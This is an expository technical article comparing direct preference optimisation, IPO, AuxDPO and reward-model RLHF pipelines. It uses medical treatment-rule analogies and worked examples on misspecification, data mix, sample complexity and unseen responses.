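The three-group trial shows how little the rewriting changes. If the log-odds of treatment must be a straight line in severity and β is 1 point, Ana's best-fitting line, with effects of −2.5, 2 and 6.5, becomes a rule that treats 8% of mild patients, 88% of moderate ones and 99.8% of severe ones. Ben searches the same set of rules for the highest policy value, minus a KL penalty for departing from a coin toss. His rule treats almost no mild patients, 99.9% of severe ones and 27% of moderate ones, which is the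 best rate under this penalty for patients whom the drug harms by 1 point. Ana and Ben use the same class of rules and the same β, so their results differ only because she chooses the rule that best fits the data and he chooses the one with the highest penalised value. DPO also fits the data, but with a logistic likelihood instead of squared error.

| | Ana | Ben | Reward-model pipeline | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
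| What the method estimates | Effect of treatment | Value of each rule | Reward of each response | Reward, written as a policy |
| Criterion | Prediction error | Estimated policy value | Likelihood of the preferences, then estimated reward minus KL penalty | Likelihood of the preferences |
| Where the rule comes from | A cut-off at zero | The search | Optimisation against the reward model | The fitted reward is already a policy |

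The reward-model pipeline is closer to Ben's method than DPO is. Its second stage searches a class of policies for the one with the highest average estimated reward, minus the penalty. Ben does much the same when he takes his scores from an outcome model. DPO never estimates how well a policy would do. Rafailov and colleagues accurately describe its procedure as a "single stage policy learning approach", but they also say that DPO is equivalent to fitting a rewritten Bradley–Terry model.

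Kato's result that direct policy learning is a least-squares problem depends on confining predictions to −1 and +1, so it doesn't remove the distinction between learning a decision directly and predicting effects. Larger effects still carry more weight in the search, but the predictions don't have to match their size. In DPO, the implicit reward gap must match the size of the true gap, so the best policy changes even when the preferred answer stays the same. If the share of people who prefer B rises from 75% to 90%, B's probability under the best policy rises from 0.25 to 0.50, and at 99% it is 0.92. The best policy under a KL penalty depends on the size of the reward gap, so this is not a defect in DPO, but it means any error in the estimated gap changes the policy.

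A closer parallel is Kato's version for rules that treat patients with some probability, which uses a squared penalty. A rule's shortfall in penalised value is then a squared prediction error, so regression and value maximisation agree even within a restricted class. With the KL penalty they no longer agree, because a policy's shortfall is its divergence from π\*, averaged over the responses that the policy itself would give. The DPO loss instead measures errors in predicted preferences, averaged over the recorded pairs. The two columns in the two-response example therefore rank the policies differently.

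### What a direct method would maximise

Ben's counterpart would maximise an estimate of how well the policy performs. With preference data, the natural measure is the *win rate*, the chance that people prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed comparison policy μ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose maximising the win rate minus a KL penalty, without assuming that preferences come from rewards. They call this method identity preference optimisation (IPO).

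In the two-response example, B's win rate is 0.25 higher than A's whatever the comparison policy, if a response counts as having an even chance against itself. With β at 1, the best policy multiplies the odds on B by exp(0.25), which raises its probability from 0.10 to about 0.12. If everyone preferred B, the difference in win rate would be 0.5 and the probability about 0.15, whereas DPO would push it towards 1. Even unanimous labels can't outweigh the penalty, because a win rate can't exceed 1. A β of 1 is a much heavier penalty relative to win rates than to rewards, because win rates vary less. With β at 0.1, B's probability would be 0.58 in the original example and 0.94 if everyone preferred B.

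The goal depends on the comparison policy, μ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats μ as a sampling strategy that the developer chooses when collecting pairs. Suppose that most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Then B has the highest win rate if μ usually gives C, but A has the highest if μ usually gives B. No reward can describe such a cycle, because all three reward differences would have to be positive, but they must add up to zero. Rafailov and colleagues mention an alternative goal from earlier research on learning from comparisons, the *von Neumann winner*, which is a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy.

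Although IPO's objective is a win rate, it is fitted by regression. For each record, it minimises the squared difference between the log-ratio gap (the implicit reward gap divided by β) and the target 1/(2β). *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) contrasts this uniform target with DPO's aim of matching the true reward gap of each pair. When people disagree, however, IPO's targets partly cancel. With β at 1, three records in four have a target of 0.5 in B's favour and the fourth has 0.5 in A's, so the average is 0.25 in B's favour, which equals the difference in win rate. The size of the majority still matters, but as a probability instead of log-odds. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the only minimum of this loss is the best policy for the penalised win rate. Their proof assumes that the policy can put any probabilities on the responses in the data, so it doesn't cover a restricted class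 of policies.

A literal version of Ben's search would estimate each candidate policy's win rate and keep the best candidate. With recorded pairs, this would require inverse-propensity weights, which count each response in proportion to how much more likely the candidate is to write it than the policy that produced it. A candidate that makes every token of a 500-token response 2% more likely would give that response a weight of about 20,000, so a few records would dominate the estimate. The alternatives are to collect new judgements on the candidate's own responses, or to train a model that predicts win rates and optimise against it, which reintroduces prediction.

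### Where the comparison strains

A drug trial shows only one of each patient's two potential outcomes. A preference record covers both responses to a prompt, but it shows only which one won, not by how much. The trial measured a gain of 8 points for severe patients, whereas a reward gap of ln 3 is calculated entirely from how often people disagree. If everyone finds B slightly better, the records look the same as if everyone finds it far better. A reward gap is therefore partly a measure of consensus, and a large gap doesn't necessarily mean a large benefit.

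The number of possible responses also matters. A treatment rule that gives the drug to 30% of a group withholds it from the other 70%, so one number specifies the rule for that group. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and IPO control only the ratio between the probabilities of two compared responses. Suppose the example has a third response, C, which never appears in the data. The DPO loss requires A to be three times as likely as B, but probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 for A, B and C satisfy it as well as 0.003, 0.001 and 0.996. In the reward-model pipeline, the KL penalty covers everything the policy writes, so C's probability has a definite best value, though that value depends on what the reward model predicts for a response nobody judged.

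The KL penalty also changes what counts as a good decision. Ana and Ben both want the best average outcome, which in the two-response example would mean always giving B. By that standard, a policy that gives B a quarter of the time has a regret of about 0.82 points of reward, but it has none once the penalty is included. The closest thing to a reference policy in medicine is usual care. Grolleau and colleagues only compare new rules with usual care and don't penalise them for departing from it.

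### Dropping the logistic curve

Both pipelines also assume that the logistic function correctly converts reward gaps into preference probabilities. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows how to do without this assumption. In the paper's model, people prefer y₁ to y₀ with probability Φ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where Φ is an unknown function that never decreases. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose divergence from the reference policy stays within a fixed limit.

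With KL divergence, the best policy again has the form π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, where β now takes whatever value uses up the budget. The reward gap between two responses is therefore βt, where t is the difference in their log-ratios. The probability of a preference is Φ(βt), and since Φ is unknown, we can absorb β into it to get a single unknown function Ψ(t). Econometricians call this a *single-index model*, because the prompt and both responses influence the preference only through t. The derivation requires the policy class to contain the best policy. DPO is the special case in which the analyst fixes Ψ as a logistic curve in advance.

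A wrong curve can distort the policy in ways that adjusting β won't repair, because β only rescales all the reward gaps by the same factor. Under the logistic curve, preferences of 75% and 99% imply gaps of 1.10 and 4.60, a ratio of 4.2. Under the normal curve, another common assumption, the gaps are 0.67 and 2.33, a ratio of 3.4.

Kallus offers three ways to learn the policy when the curve is unknown. The first finds the best-fitting non-decreasing curve for each candidate policy, then picks the candidate with the highest likelihood. This can be hard to optimise, so the second method estimates the curve by regressing the recorded preferences on t. The second method is designed so that small errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. The third treats the task as a ranking problem.

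When the curve is unknown, a change in its shape could offset almost any stretching of t, so the data must limit the stretching. Comparisons among three or more responses do this, because t for A against C must equal t for A against B plus t for B against C. If the comparisons are varied enough, only a uniform change of scale preserves all these sums, and the divergence budget then sets the scale.

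In the two-response example, the policy that gives B a probability of 0.25 has a KL divergence of 0.092 from the reference. An analyst who has a KL budget of 0.092 and knows only that B is better would raise B's probability until the budget ran out and arrive at the same policy. With many prompts, the budget applies to the average divergence, so the analyst also has to know where the reward gaps are largest.

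The single-index approach needs less information about rewards than DPO does, much as a treatment rule needs only the sign of an effect, but it still predicts preferences. Kallus's guarantees bound the policy's error by how closely its log-ratios match those of the best policy, up to a common scale and a constant for each prompt. The relative sizes of the reward gaps therefore still have to be right, even without the logistic curve.

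## When the two pipelines learn different policies from unlimited data

The proof by Swamy and colleagues that DPO and the reward-model pipeline return the same policy requires the reward models and the policies to express the same rewards, which they often don't in practice. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) paired a policy of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion. A developer short of computing power may instead limit the policy by training only a small part of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that the relative merits of the two pipelines depend on the models' expressiveness, the amount of data and misspecification.

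Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, isolate the effect of misspecification. They assume perfect optimisation and unlimited preference data that follow the Bradley–Terry model, so any difference between the pipelines comes from what the reward model and the policy can represent. They judge each policy by its penalised value, the average true reward minus the KL penalty.

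### One prompt and three responses

Most of their examples are variations on one small problem. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. A and B each have a reward of 12, and C has a reward of 0. With β at 1, the best policy splits almost all the probability evenly between A and B.

A restricted policy has one adjustable number, θ, between −2 and 2. It gives responses A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make C rare only by making A or B even rarer. A restricted reward model has the same limitation, because C's score must lie halfway between A's and B's. The table shows the penalised value of the policy that each pipeline learns. The reference policy's value is 8.

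| Policies available | Reward models available | Reward-model pipeline | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | 11.59 | 11.59 |
| Restricted | Any | 9.93 | 8.00 |
| Any | Restricted | 8.00 | 11.59 |
| Restricted | Restricted | 8.00 | 8.00 |

With no restrictions, the reward model learns the true reward gaps, DPO's implicit reward matches them too, and both pipelines find the best policy.

If the policy class is too small but the reward class is large enough, the pipeline still learns the true rewards, and its second stage picks the available policy with the highest penalised value. DPO is limited to the same policies, so it can't do better, and in this example it does worse. The pipeline sets θ to 2, which gives A a probability of 87% and C 12%. (Setting θ to −2, which favours B, is equally good.) DPO leaves θ at 0, which has the lowest penalised value of any policy in the class. It does so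 because people are evenly split between A and B, and a policy can match that split only at θ = 0. Nearly everyone prefers A to C, which pushes θ up, but nearly everyone also prefers B to C, which pushes it down by the same amount.

If the reward class is too small but the policy class is not, the same cancellation makes the reward model score all three responses equally, so the second stage returns the reference policy unchanged. DPO has no separate reward model, so its implicit reward can fit the preferences exactly, and it learns the optimal policy.

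If the reward class and the policy class are both too small but express the same rewards, the two pipelines learn the same reward, because they fit the same set of rewards to the same preferences. The policy that DPO learns is already the best available policy for that reward, so the second stage of the reward-model pipeline returns the same policy.

When the two classes fall short in different ways, either pipeline can produce the better policy. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, β is 0.1, and the only available reward model scores the responses 0.1, −0.1 and 0, wrongly rating B below C. Yet the resulting policy has a penalised value of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO. DPO's implicit reward predicts the preferences more accurately, so the better estimate gives the worse decision, as with Ana's straight line. Another example shows that a more expressive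 reward model can make the policy worse. Its closest fit is twice the true rewards, which leads the pipeline to push a restricted policy further than it should. The loss is only about five millionths of a point of reward, so this example matters only in principle.

Shi and colleagues expect the policy to fall short more often than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose the first word according to everything that might follow. Under the KL penalty, the value of a first word is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the continuations the reference policy would write. Suppose β is 1 and a first word leads to a reward of 4 one time in ten and a reward of 0 otherwise. Its value is about 1.85. If the reference policy wrote the response with a reward of 4 half the time, the value would be about 3.32, even though the rewards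 are the same. The policy therefore has to learn a mixture of the rewards and the reference policy's probabilities, which can be much more complicated than the rewards alone. Shi and colleagues prove that this can also increase the amount of data DPO needs.

### How often each pair appears

In the example above, DPO fails to improve the policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can also make the policy worse. They use the same kind of restricted policy, without limits on θ, and set the true rewards of A, B and C to 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy again gives each response a probability of one third, so its average reward is 1.

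Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of people prefer B to A, 73% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. With β at 1, the value that reproduces their DPO results, θ would have to be −0.5 to match the preferences between A and B, 1 to match those between A and C, and −2 to match those between B and C. No single value does all three. DPO settles on a compromise, which depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset:

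| Comparisons of A–B, B–C, A–C | θ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5, 5, 18 | about 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |

Gopalan and colleagues report the first and last rows, and the middle row follows from the same loss. In the last row, DPO makes the best response the least likely, and the average reward is about a tenth lower than before training. Labelling errors don't cause this, because the preference percentages for each pair are exactly right. More data wouldn't help either, since multiplying every count by a thousand gives the same θ. Depending on the mix of pairs, DPO can end anywhere between −2 and 1.

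A sufficiently expressive reward model would learn the scores 1, 2 and 0 (up to a constant) from any of these datasets. Policy optimisation would then set θ to about −1, for an average reward of 1.42. With accurate rewards, the reward-model pipeline can't end with a lower average reward than it started with, because the reference policy is always available and incurs no penalty. Optimisation would replace it only with a policy whose extra reward is at least as large as its penalty.

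Every response has a one-in-three chance under the reference policy, and every pair appears in the data, so the failure does not come from poor *coverage*, meaning that the data leave out responses the learned policy will choose. But the failure does require some pairs to appear more often than others. If developers drew both responses in each pair from this reference policy, the three pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve the policy.

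IPO, whose guarantee doesn't cover restricted policies, is also vulnerable. On the lopsided dataset it reaches an average reward of 0.969.

The choice of pairs matters even without misspecification, but less. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* assumes that the policy class contains the best policy. The choice of pairs then affects how precisely a limited number of labels determines the policy's parameters, and so how quickly DPO approaches the best policy. If the class doesn't contain the best policy, the choice also changes which policy DPO approaches.

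### Two ways of weighing errors

These results have a common cause. For any pair of responses, let Δ\* be the true reward gap and Δ the gap in implicit reward. Shi and colleagues' calculations imply that, unless θ is at a limit, DPO stops where

E[(σ(Δ\*) − σ(Δ)) · dΔ/dθ] = 0, averaging over the recorded pairs.

The policy with the highest penalised value instead satisfies

E[(Δ\* − Δ) · dΔ/dθ] = 0, averaging over pairs drawn from the policy itself.

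If the policy can match every true gap, all the errors are zero and both conditions hold, however common each pair is. If the policy is too restricted to do this, some errors remain, and the two conditions weight them differently.

In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the pair A and C makes up 83% of the lopsided dataset, but only 9% of the pairs of different responses drawn from the best restricted policy. DPO therefore gives most weight to a comparison that has little effect on that policy's value.

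DPO also differs in measuring errors in probability, where they can't exceed 1. In Shi and colleagues' example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, consider the policy with θ at 1. Its implicit reward puts A ahead of C by 1 point, when the true gap is 12. The error is 11 points in reward but only 0.27 in probability, because the policy implies that 73% of people prefer A when nearly everyone does. The policy also puts A ahead of B by 2 points, when they are equal. This error is much smaller in reward but larger in probability, at 0.38. Raising θ would improve the penalised value, but DPO moves θ back towards 0.

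Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as a projection. Among the rewards that the policy class can express, it finds the one with the smallest KL divergence between the true and predicted preferences, summed over the recorded comparisons. In Swamy and colleagues' account, the reward-model pipeline makes two projections. The first goes from the data to the reward models and, like DPO's, gives more weight to common pairs. The second goes from the ideal policy for the learned reward to the available policies, and it weights errors by how often the policy itself would give each response. An unbalanced dataset can affect only the first projection, and it has no effect there if the reward model is accurate, because there are no errors to weight.

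### Sampling new pairs during training

In *online DPO*, the current policy generates new responses during training, and people or a reward model compare them. This changes which pairs DPO learns from, but DPO still measures errors in probabilities.

Shi and colleagues show that online DPO may not be enough when only the policy class is too small. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, it still leaves θ at 0 when it uses their sampler, PILAF, which makes DPO's updates approximate those that would maximise the penalised value. PILAF favours pairs with a wide gap in implicit reward to offset the limited range of probabilities. The approximation is good only when the implicit gaps are already close to the true ones, but here the restricted policy can put A at most 2 points ahead of C, while the true gap is 12. Drawing both responses directly from the current policy also leaves θ at 0.

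Online DPO does help in their example where both classes are too small and express the same rewards. The only other change is that A now has a reward of 24. Ordinary DPO and the reward-model pipeline both set θ to about 0.76, for a penalised value of 15.6. Online DPO, with pairs drawn from the current policy, raises θ to 2 and the value to 20.3, the highest a restricted policy can reach. Comparisons of A with B and of A with C push θ up, and only comparisons of B with C push it down. B–C pairs make up a third of the fixed dataset. With online sampling, the policy produces B less often as θ rises, and at θ = 2, fewer than 2% of the pairs with two different responses are B–C. When A and B had equal rewards, comparing them also limited the rise in θ, so the new samples didn't help.

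Both results show only that such cases exist. In these examples, whether online DPO helps depends on the rewards, not on whether the reward model is restricted. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and an unrestricted reward model, only the policy class is too small, and online DPO matches the pipeline. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0 and a restricted reward model, the policy and reward model classes are both too small, and online DPO doesn't help.

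### Fitting the part that the policy can't express

Gopalan and colleagues propose a different remedy, based on the geometry of the problem. The rewards of A, B and C form a point in three-dimensional space. When β is 1, the implicit rewards of restricted policies lie on the line (θ, −θ, 0), apart from a constant added to all three. The true rewards, (1, 2, 0), are not on this line, so DPO picks the closest point on it, and which point is closest depends on the mix of pairs. A language model has far more possible responses than parameters, so its implicit rewards form a curved surface in a much larger space. Close to the reference policy the surface is nearly flat, and a large β keeps the policy there.

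Near the reference policy, policy optimisation depends on less of the reward than DPO tries to fit. A small change in θ moves probability between A and B and barely affects C, so only the difference between A's and B's rewards matters. The rewards (1, 2, 0) therefore lead to the same policy as (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which is on the line. The two differ by (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the policy can't express and which doesn't affect the best small change in θ.

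AuxDPO adds an auxiliary number to the implicit reward of each response. These numbers are limited to combinations, such as (1.5, 1.5, 0), that don't alter the best small change to the policy. The developer fits them together with the policy and discards them after training. They let DPO fit rewards that its policy alone could not represent, much as a separate reward model would.

In the three-response example, AuxDPO sets θ to −0.5 with either dataset, which gives an average reward of 1.20. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO comes close to the best available policy when β is large enough. The example's β of 1 isn't large, and the best θ is about −1. The penalised value is 1.12 for AuxDPO and 1.11 for ordinary DPO with equal counts, while the best possible is 1.15. AuxDPO's main advantage here is that its result doesn't depend on the mix of pairs.

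In tests on three language models with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO in all 12 comparisons, which covered two benchmarks and two kinds of training data. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, its accuracy was 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When it was trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, its accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when training could change only a few parameters, which is where misspecification should be worst.

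It is less clear that the gains come from the mechanism in the theory. The theory considers every possible response, and there are far more possible responses than parameters. But the training data contain far fewer responses than the largest model's 8 billion parameters, so the exact constraint would generally force every auxiliary number to zero and turn AuxDPO back into DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty and add a term that stops the numbers from shrinking to zero. They also don't compare AuxDPO with the reward-model pipeline it is meant to imitate.

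### How treatment rules differ

Ben does better than Ana when her effect model is poor, and DPO does better than the reward-model pipeline when the reward model is poor, but for different reasons. Ben compares rules by their value, so he doesn't need to model the effect. DPO's implicit reward can fit preferences that the separate reward model can't, much as an analyst could outperform Ana by replacing her straight line with a flexible regression.

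Restricting the policy class affects Ben's method and DPO differently. Limiting Ben to small trees may lower the highest value he can reach, but with unlimited data he still finds the best small tree. The limit on his rules doesn't restrict what the effects can be. In DPO, the policy class also determines which rewards the model can represent, so any restriction on the policy limits how well DPO can fit the preferences.

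The closest parallel arises when Ben takes the shortcut of minimising a *surrogate loss*, such as EARL's smooth penalty, instead of searching exactly. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, prove that common surrogates lead to a rule that is best overall if the permitted set contains one. Otherwise, most of them can miss even the best permitted rule. In their example, the ideal classifier selects the first and third of three groups, but the constraint permits only classifiers that select everyone above some level. The best of these selects the third group alone. Minimising the *hinge loss*, which support vector machines use, leads to this classifier, but minimising the exponential loss leads to one that selects everybody. The same theory applies to treatment rules.

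The hinge loss works because it weights each group by how much a wrong decision would worsen outcomes, whereas the logistic loss, which DPO uses, does not. If selection is right for 90% of one group's members and 60% of another's, the first group should count four times as much as the second. Under the logistic loss, it counts about 18 times as much, by Kitagawa and colleagues' formula. Even the hinge loss can fail if the classifier's score must also be a linear function of the characteristics. This may partly explain why the two versions of EARL with different penalties disagreed about so many patients.

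When the policy class is the weak point, the reward-model pipeline resembles Ben's method. Suppose the hospital in the three-group trial requires a rule with a straight-line score. An analyst could estimate the effect in each group separately and then search the straight-line rules for the one with the highest predicted gain. This gives the rule Ben chose. DPO is closer to Ana's method of fitting the straight line to the effects.

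## What limited data and unseen responses change

Preference datasets are finite and contain only a few of the responses a model might write. Even if the two pipelines would learn the same policy from unlimited data, one may need fewer comparisons to learn it. They also differ in how they handle responses that nobody has judged.

### Counting parameters

Nika and colleagues compare the pipelines in a simple setting. The reward is a weighted sum of d_R features of the prompt and response. The logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of d_P features, up to a constant for each prompt. Both classes contain the truth, and training always finds the exact optimum. The measure of performance is the average reward that the learned policy loses relative to the best possible policy, ignoring the KL penalty. With n preference pairs, the error from limited data is of order

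√(d_R/n) for the reward-model pipeline and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

Both policies also lose some reward because the penalty keeps them closer to the reference policy. This loss is at most β times the best policy's divergence from the reference policy.

Suppose both classes have 1,000 features and β is 0.1. With 10,000 pairs, the formulas give errors of 0.32 for the pipeline and 1 for DPO. With a million pairs, they give 0.03 and 0.01. The two errors are equal at n = d/β², which is 100,000 pairs here. The formulas leave out constants, so only the pattern is informative. DPO's error starts higher but shrinks faster, as 1/n instead of 1/√n. These are the same two rates that appeared for treatment rules.

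A developer can't avoid the loss from the penalty by making β tiny, because β is in the denominator of DPO's error. The best compromise sets β to about √(d_P/n), which makes DPO's error about √(d_P/n). The pipeline's error has the same form, but it depends on the number of features in the reward rather than the policy. If the reward needs 100 features and the policy needs 1,000, the pipeline's error is about a third of DPO's.

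When no available reward model matches the true reward, the bound on the pipeline's loss gains a constant term equal to twice the largest error of the best linear approximation. More data doesn't reduce this term. DPO can avoid the extra loss if its policy class still contains the best penalised policy and the developer lowers β as the dataset grows.

Shi and colleagues object to the performance measure because it ignores the KL penalty. Both pipelines are designed to maximise reward minus that penalty, so the measure marks them down for doing this perfectly, as in the two-response example. It also favours the reward-model pipeline, which can avoid the penalty by setting β to zero, although this isn't an option if β is part of the goal.

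The two bounds can't be used to rank the methods either. Shi and colleagues point out that when rewards and policies use the same features, the two methods fit the same weights and need the same amount of data. Both bounds then apply to the same policy, and the gap between them comes from the analysis. One pipeline can need less data than the other only if its target is easier to learn.

### When only a few features matter

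Shi and colleagues construct a case where the reward is easier to learn directly than through DPO. Each response has two tokens. The reward for the first depends on only k of its d features, and the reward for the second depends on a single feature, whose weight they assume is known. A reward model limited to at most k non-zero weights predicts reward gaps with an average squared error of order k log d / n. The error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of order d/n, whichever estimator the developer uses.

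If the reward depends on k = 50 of d = 1,000 features, k log d is about 345. Ignoring constants, DPO then needs about three times as many pairs as a reward model to reach the same accuracy. A share of 5% is plausible. In an earlier study cited by Shi and colleagues, an effective reward model needed between 4.2% and 7.5% of the available features.

DPO can't exploit the small number of relevant features because, as explained earlier, a first token's value to the policy also depends on which tokens the reference policy is likely to produce next. Suppose three first words are equally polite, so a reward model can score them identically, but the reference policy follows them with a correct second word 10%, 40% and 80% of the time. If a correct second word earns 2 points and β is 1, this adds 0.49, 1.27 and 1.81 points to the first words' values. These probabilities may vary with every feature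 of the first word, so the policy may have to learn 1,000 weights even if only 50 features affect people's preferences.

The theorem has limited practical use. Its lower bound for DPO requires n to be at least of order d², which is a million pairs here. The estimator that achieves k log d / n has to find the best of about 10^85 possible sets of 50 features. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical alternative that penalises the total size of the weights, but they prove only that its error is at most of order √(k log d / n). With a million pairs, this bound is about 0.019, whereas their upper bound for DPO is about 0.001. The practical method may do better than its bound, but the proof doesn't show that it outperforms DPO.

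The proof also covers only two-token responses, although the problem of anticipating later tokens also arises with longer ones. Shi and colleagues ran a small experiment with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs. Separate reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the number of pairs fell. The reward models were ordinary neural networks with no limit on the number of features, so a simple reward may help even without a special estimator.

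### Why would a reward model help at all?

A reward model learns from preference pairs, so it can't contain information about human preferences that the pairs lack. Sampling responses from the current policy doesn't add any, because the reward model scores them instead of a person. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs, with no intermediate step that could lose information. Swamy and colleagues ask why fitting a reward model and then optimising the policy against it still tends to produce better models.

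One experiment trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. Both arms started with the same model and human preferences, and both used DPO as the optimiser. One arm ran DPO on the human pairs. The other fitted a reward model, which was the same network with one extra linear layer, and had the policy write 25 summaries for each post. It then ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. This second method is online DPO with a learned reward rather than the usual reinforcement learning, but the comparison isolates the effect of the reward model. GPT-4o, acting as judge, clearly preferred the summaries from the second arm. A round of the second arm's procedure also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human judgements.

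Swamy and colleagues considered five existing or plausible explanations for the gap. One is that fresh responses are more useful than old ones, but it's unclear why they would be if their scores come from a model trained on the old ones. Another is that DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that this can happen. Swamy and colleagues accept that this failure contributes to the gap, but adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close it, and both arms of their experiment used the same regulariser.

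Extra samples might also make the optimisation easier without adding information. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts in the online arm, but the win rate barely changed. They also tested whether reward models benefit more from varied data than policies do, by replacing the human pairs with pairs whose summaries all came from a single model. A round of online training still improved the DPO policy.

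The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better to new responses. The experiments support this as a description. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than rewards written as policies, and DPO's implicit rewards, which also involve a reference policy, were the least accurate. The order was the same when each model picked the best of many new summaries. But the held-out preferences came from the same source as the training data, so better generalisation to unfamiliar responses can't fully explain the difference. The separate reward model was also easier to learn, and this explanation doesn't account for that.

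Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a modest number of comparisons may be enough to train a good reward model. The second stage looks only for a policy that is optimal for that simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. On this account, the reward model narrows the search without adding information. Shi and colleagues' theorem describes a special case in which limiting the reward to k non-zero weights narrows the choice of rewards. The matching policies can have non-zero weights on every feature, so applying the same limit to DPO's search would exclude them.

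Three other results fit this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy identified good summaries about as well as larger ones did. The online arm's advantage shrank to at most about 1 percentage point when the task was to write two-word summaries, which should be about as easy to write as to judge. The advantage disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, which scores how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one that a person wrote. Computing ROUGE-L requires the human summary, and a model with access to that summary could copy it.

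These tests don't exclude the alternatives. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so less of what the policy writes will be unlike the training data, and DPO's weak control over unseen responses should matter less. With ROUGE-L, a reward model can't see the human summary of a new post, so it may have scored summaries poorly. If the explanation is right, the gap should eventually close as data accumulate. But Swamy and colleagues found that it stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points across all the dataset sizes they tried, and they infer that closing it would take far more data than they had. They conclude only that their hypothesis has the least evidence against it.

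Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, explain the gap differently. They find, in theory and experiments, that implicit rewards depend more on superficial cues in a response's specific tokens, whereas a separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the text. An implicit reward might therefore misjudge a good answer that uses unfamiliar words. They also report evidence against other explanations. If they are right, the problem is how DPO computes the reward, and it could persist on tasks where writing is no harder than judging.

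### Responses that nobody judged

The DPO loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of two compared responses but not their total, as in the earlier example with a third response. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which the data contain a single comparison, where A beat B, and the reference policy never produces the third response, C.

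| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reward-model pipeline | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the probabilities of A and B, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). It reaches its minimum whenever b is zero and a is not, so the rest of the probability can go to C. The pipeline's best policy gives C no probability, because it multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor and C's reference probability is zero. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy the pipeline can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be reached by the pipeline. Zeng, Viano and colleagues repeat the example in their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) and conclude that developers shouldn't use DPO when the preference data cover the possible responses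 poorly.

The example depends on a one-sided record, which pushes the reward gap between A and B to infinity. Song and colleagues show that the problem remains when true rewards are finite and DPO has learned them almost perfectly. Suppose the implicit rewards of A and B are each 0.01 too low and β is 0.1. Each probability is then e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of what it should be. The missing 10% goes to C, the only other response. Because the reference policy never gives C, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised value is minus infinity.

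In practice, a language model gives every response some probability, however small, so the pipeline's protection depends on how the reward model extrapolates. The KL penalty can outweigh a moderate mistake about an unseen response, but not a large one. Suppose the reference policy gives C one time in a million and A half the time, with β at 0.1. If the reward model wrongly scores C 1 point above A, the pipeline's policy gives C about 4% of the time. If the error is 2 points, it gives C 99.9% of the time.

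Xu and colleagues saw both problems in a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low when the researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Song and colleagues express this as a condition on coverage. DPO's guarantee requires a limit on how many times more likely any response can be under any policy in the class than under the reference policy. The pipeline requires such a limit only for policies near the reference policy, as long as the reward model's scores are bounded. Developers often bound the scores by clipping or rescaling them. If every score is between −R and R, the final policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β.

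That limit can still be loose. With scores between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, the limit is 20, so a policy could always give a response that the reference policy gives once in 485 million attempts. The pipeline's guarantee is never worse than DPO's in this analysis, but it may not be strong.

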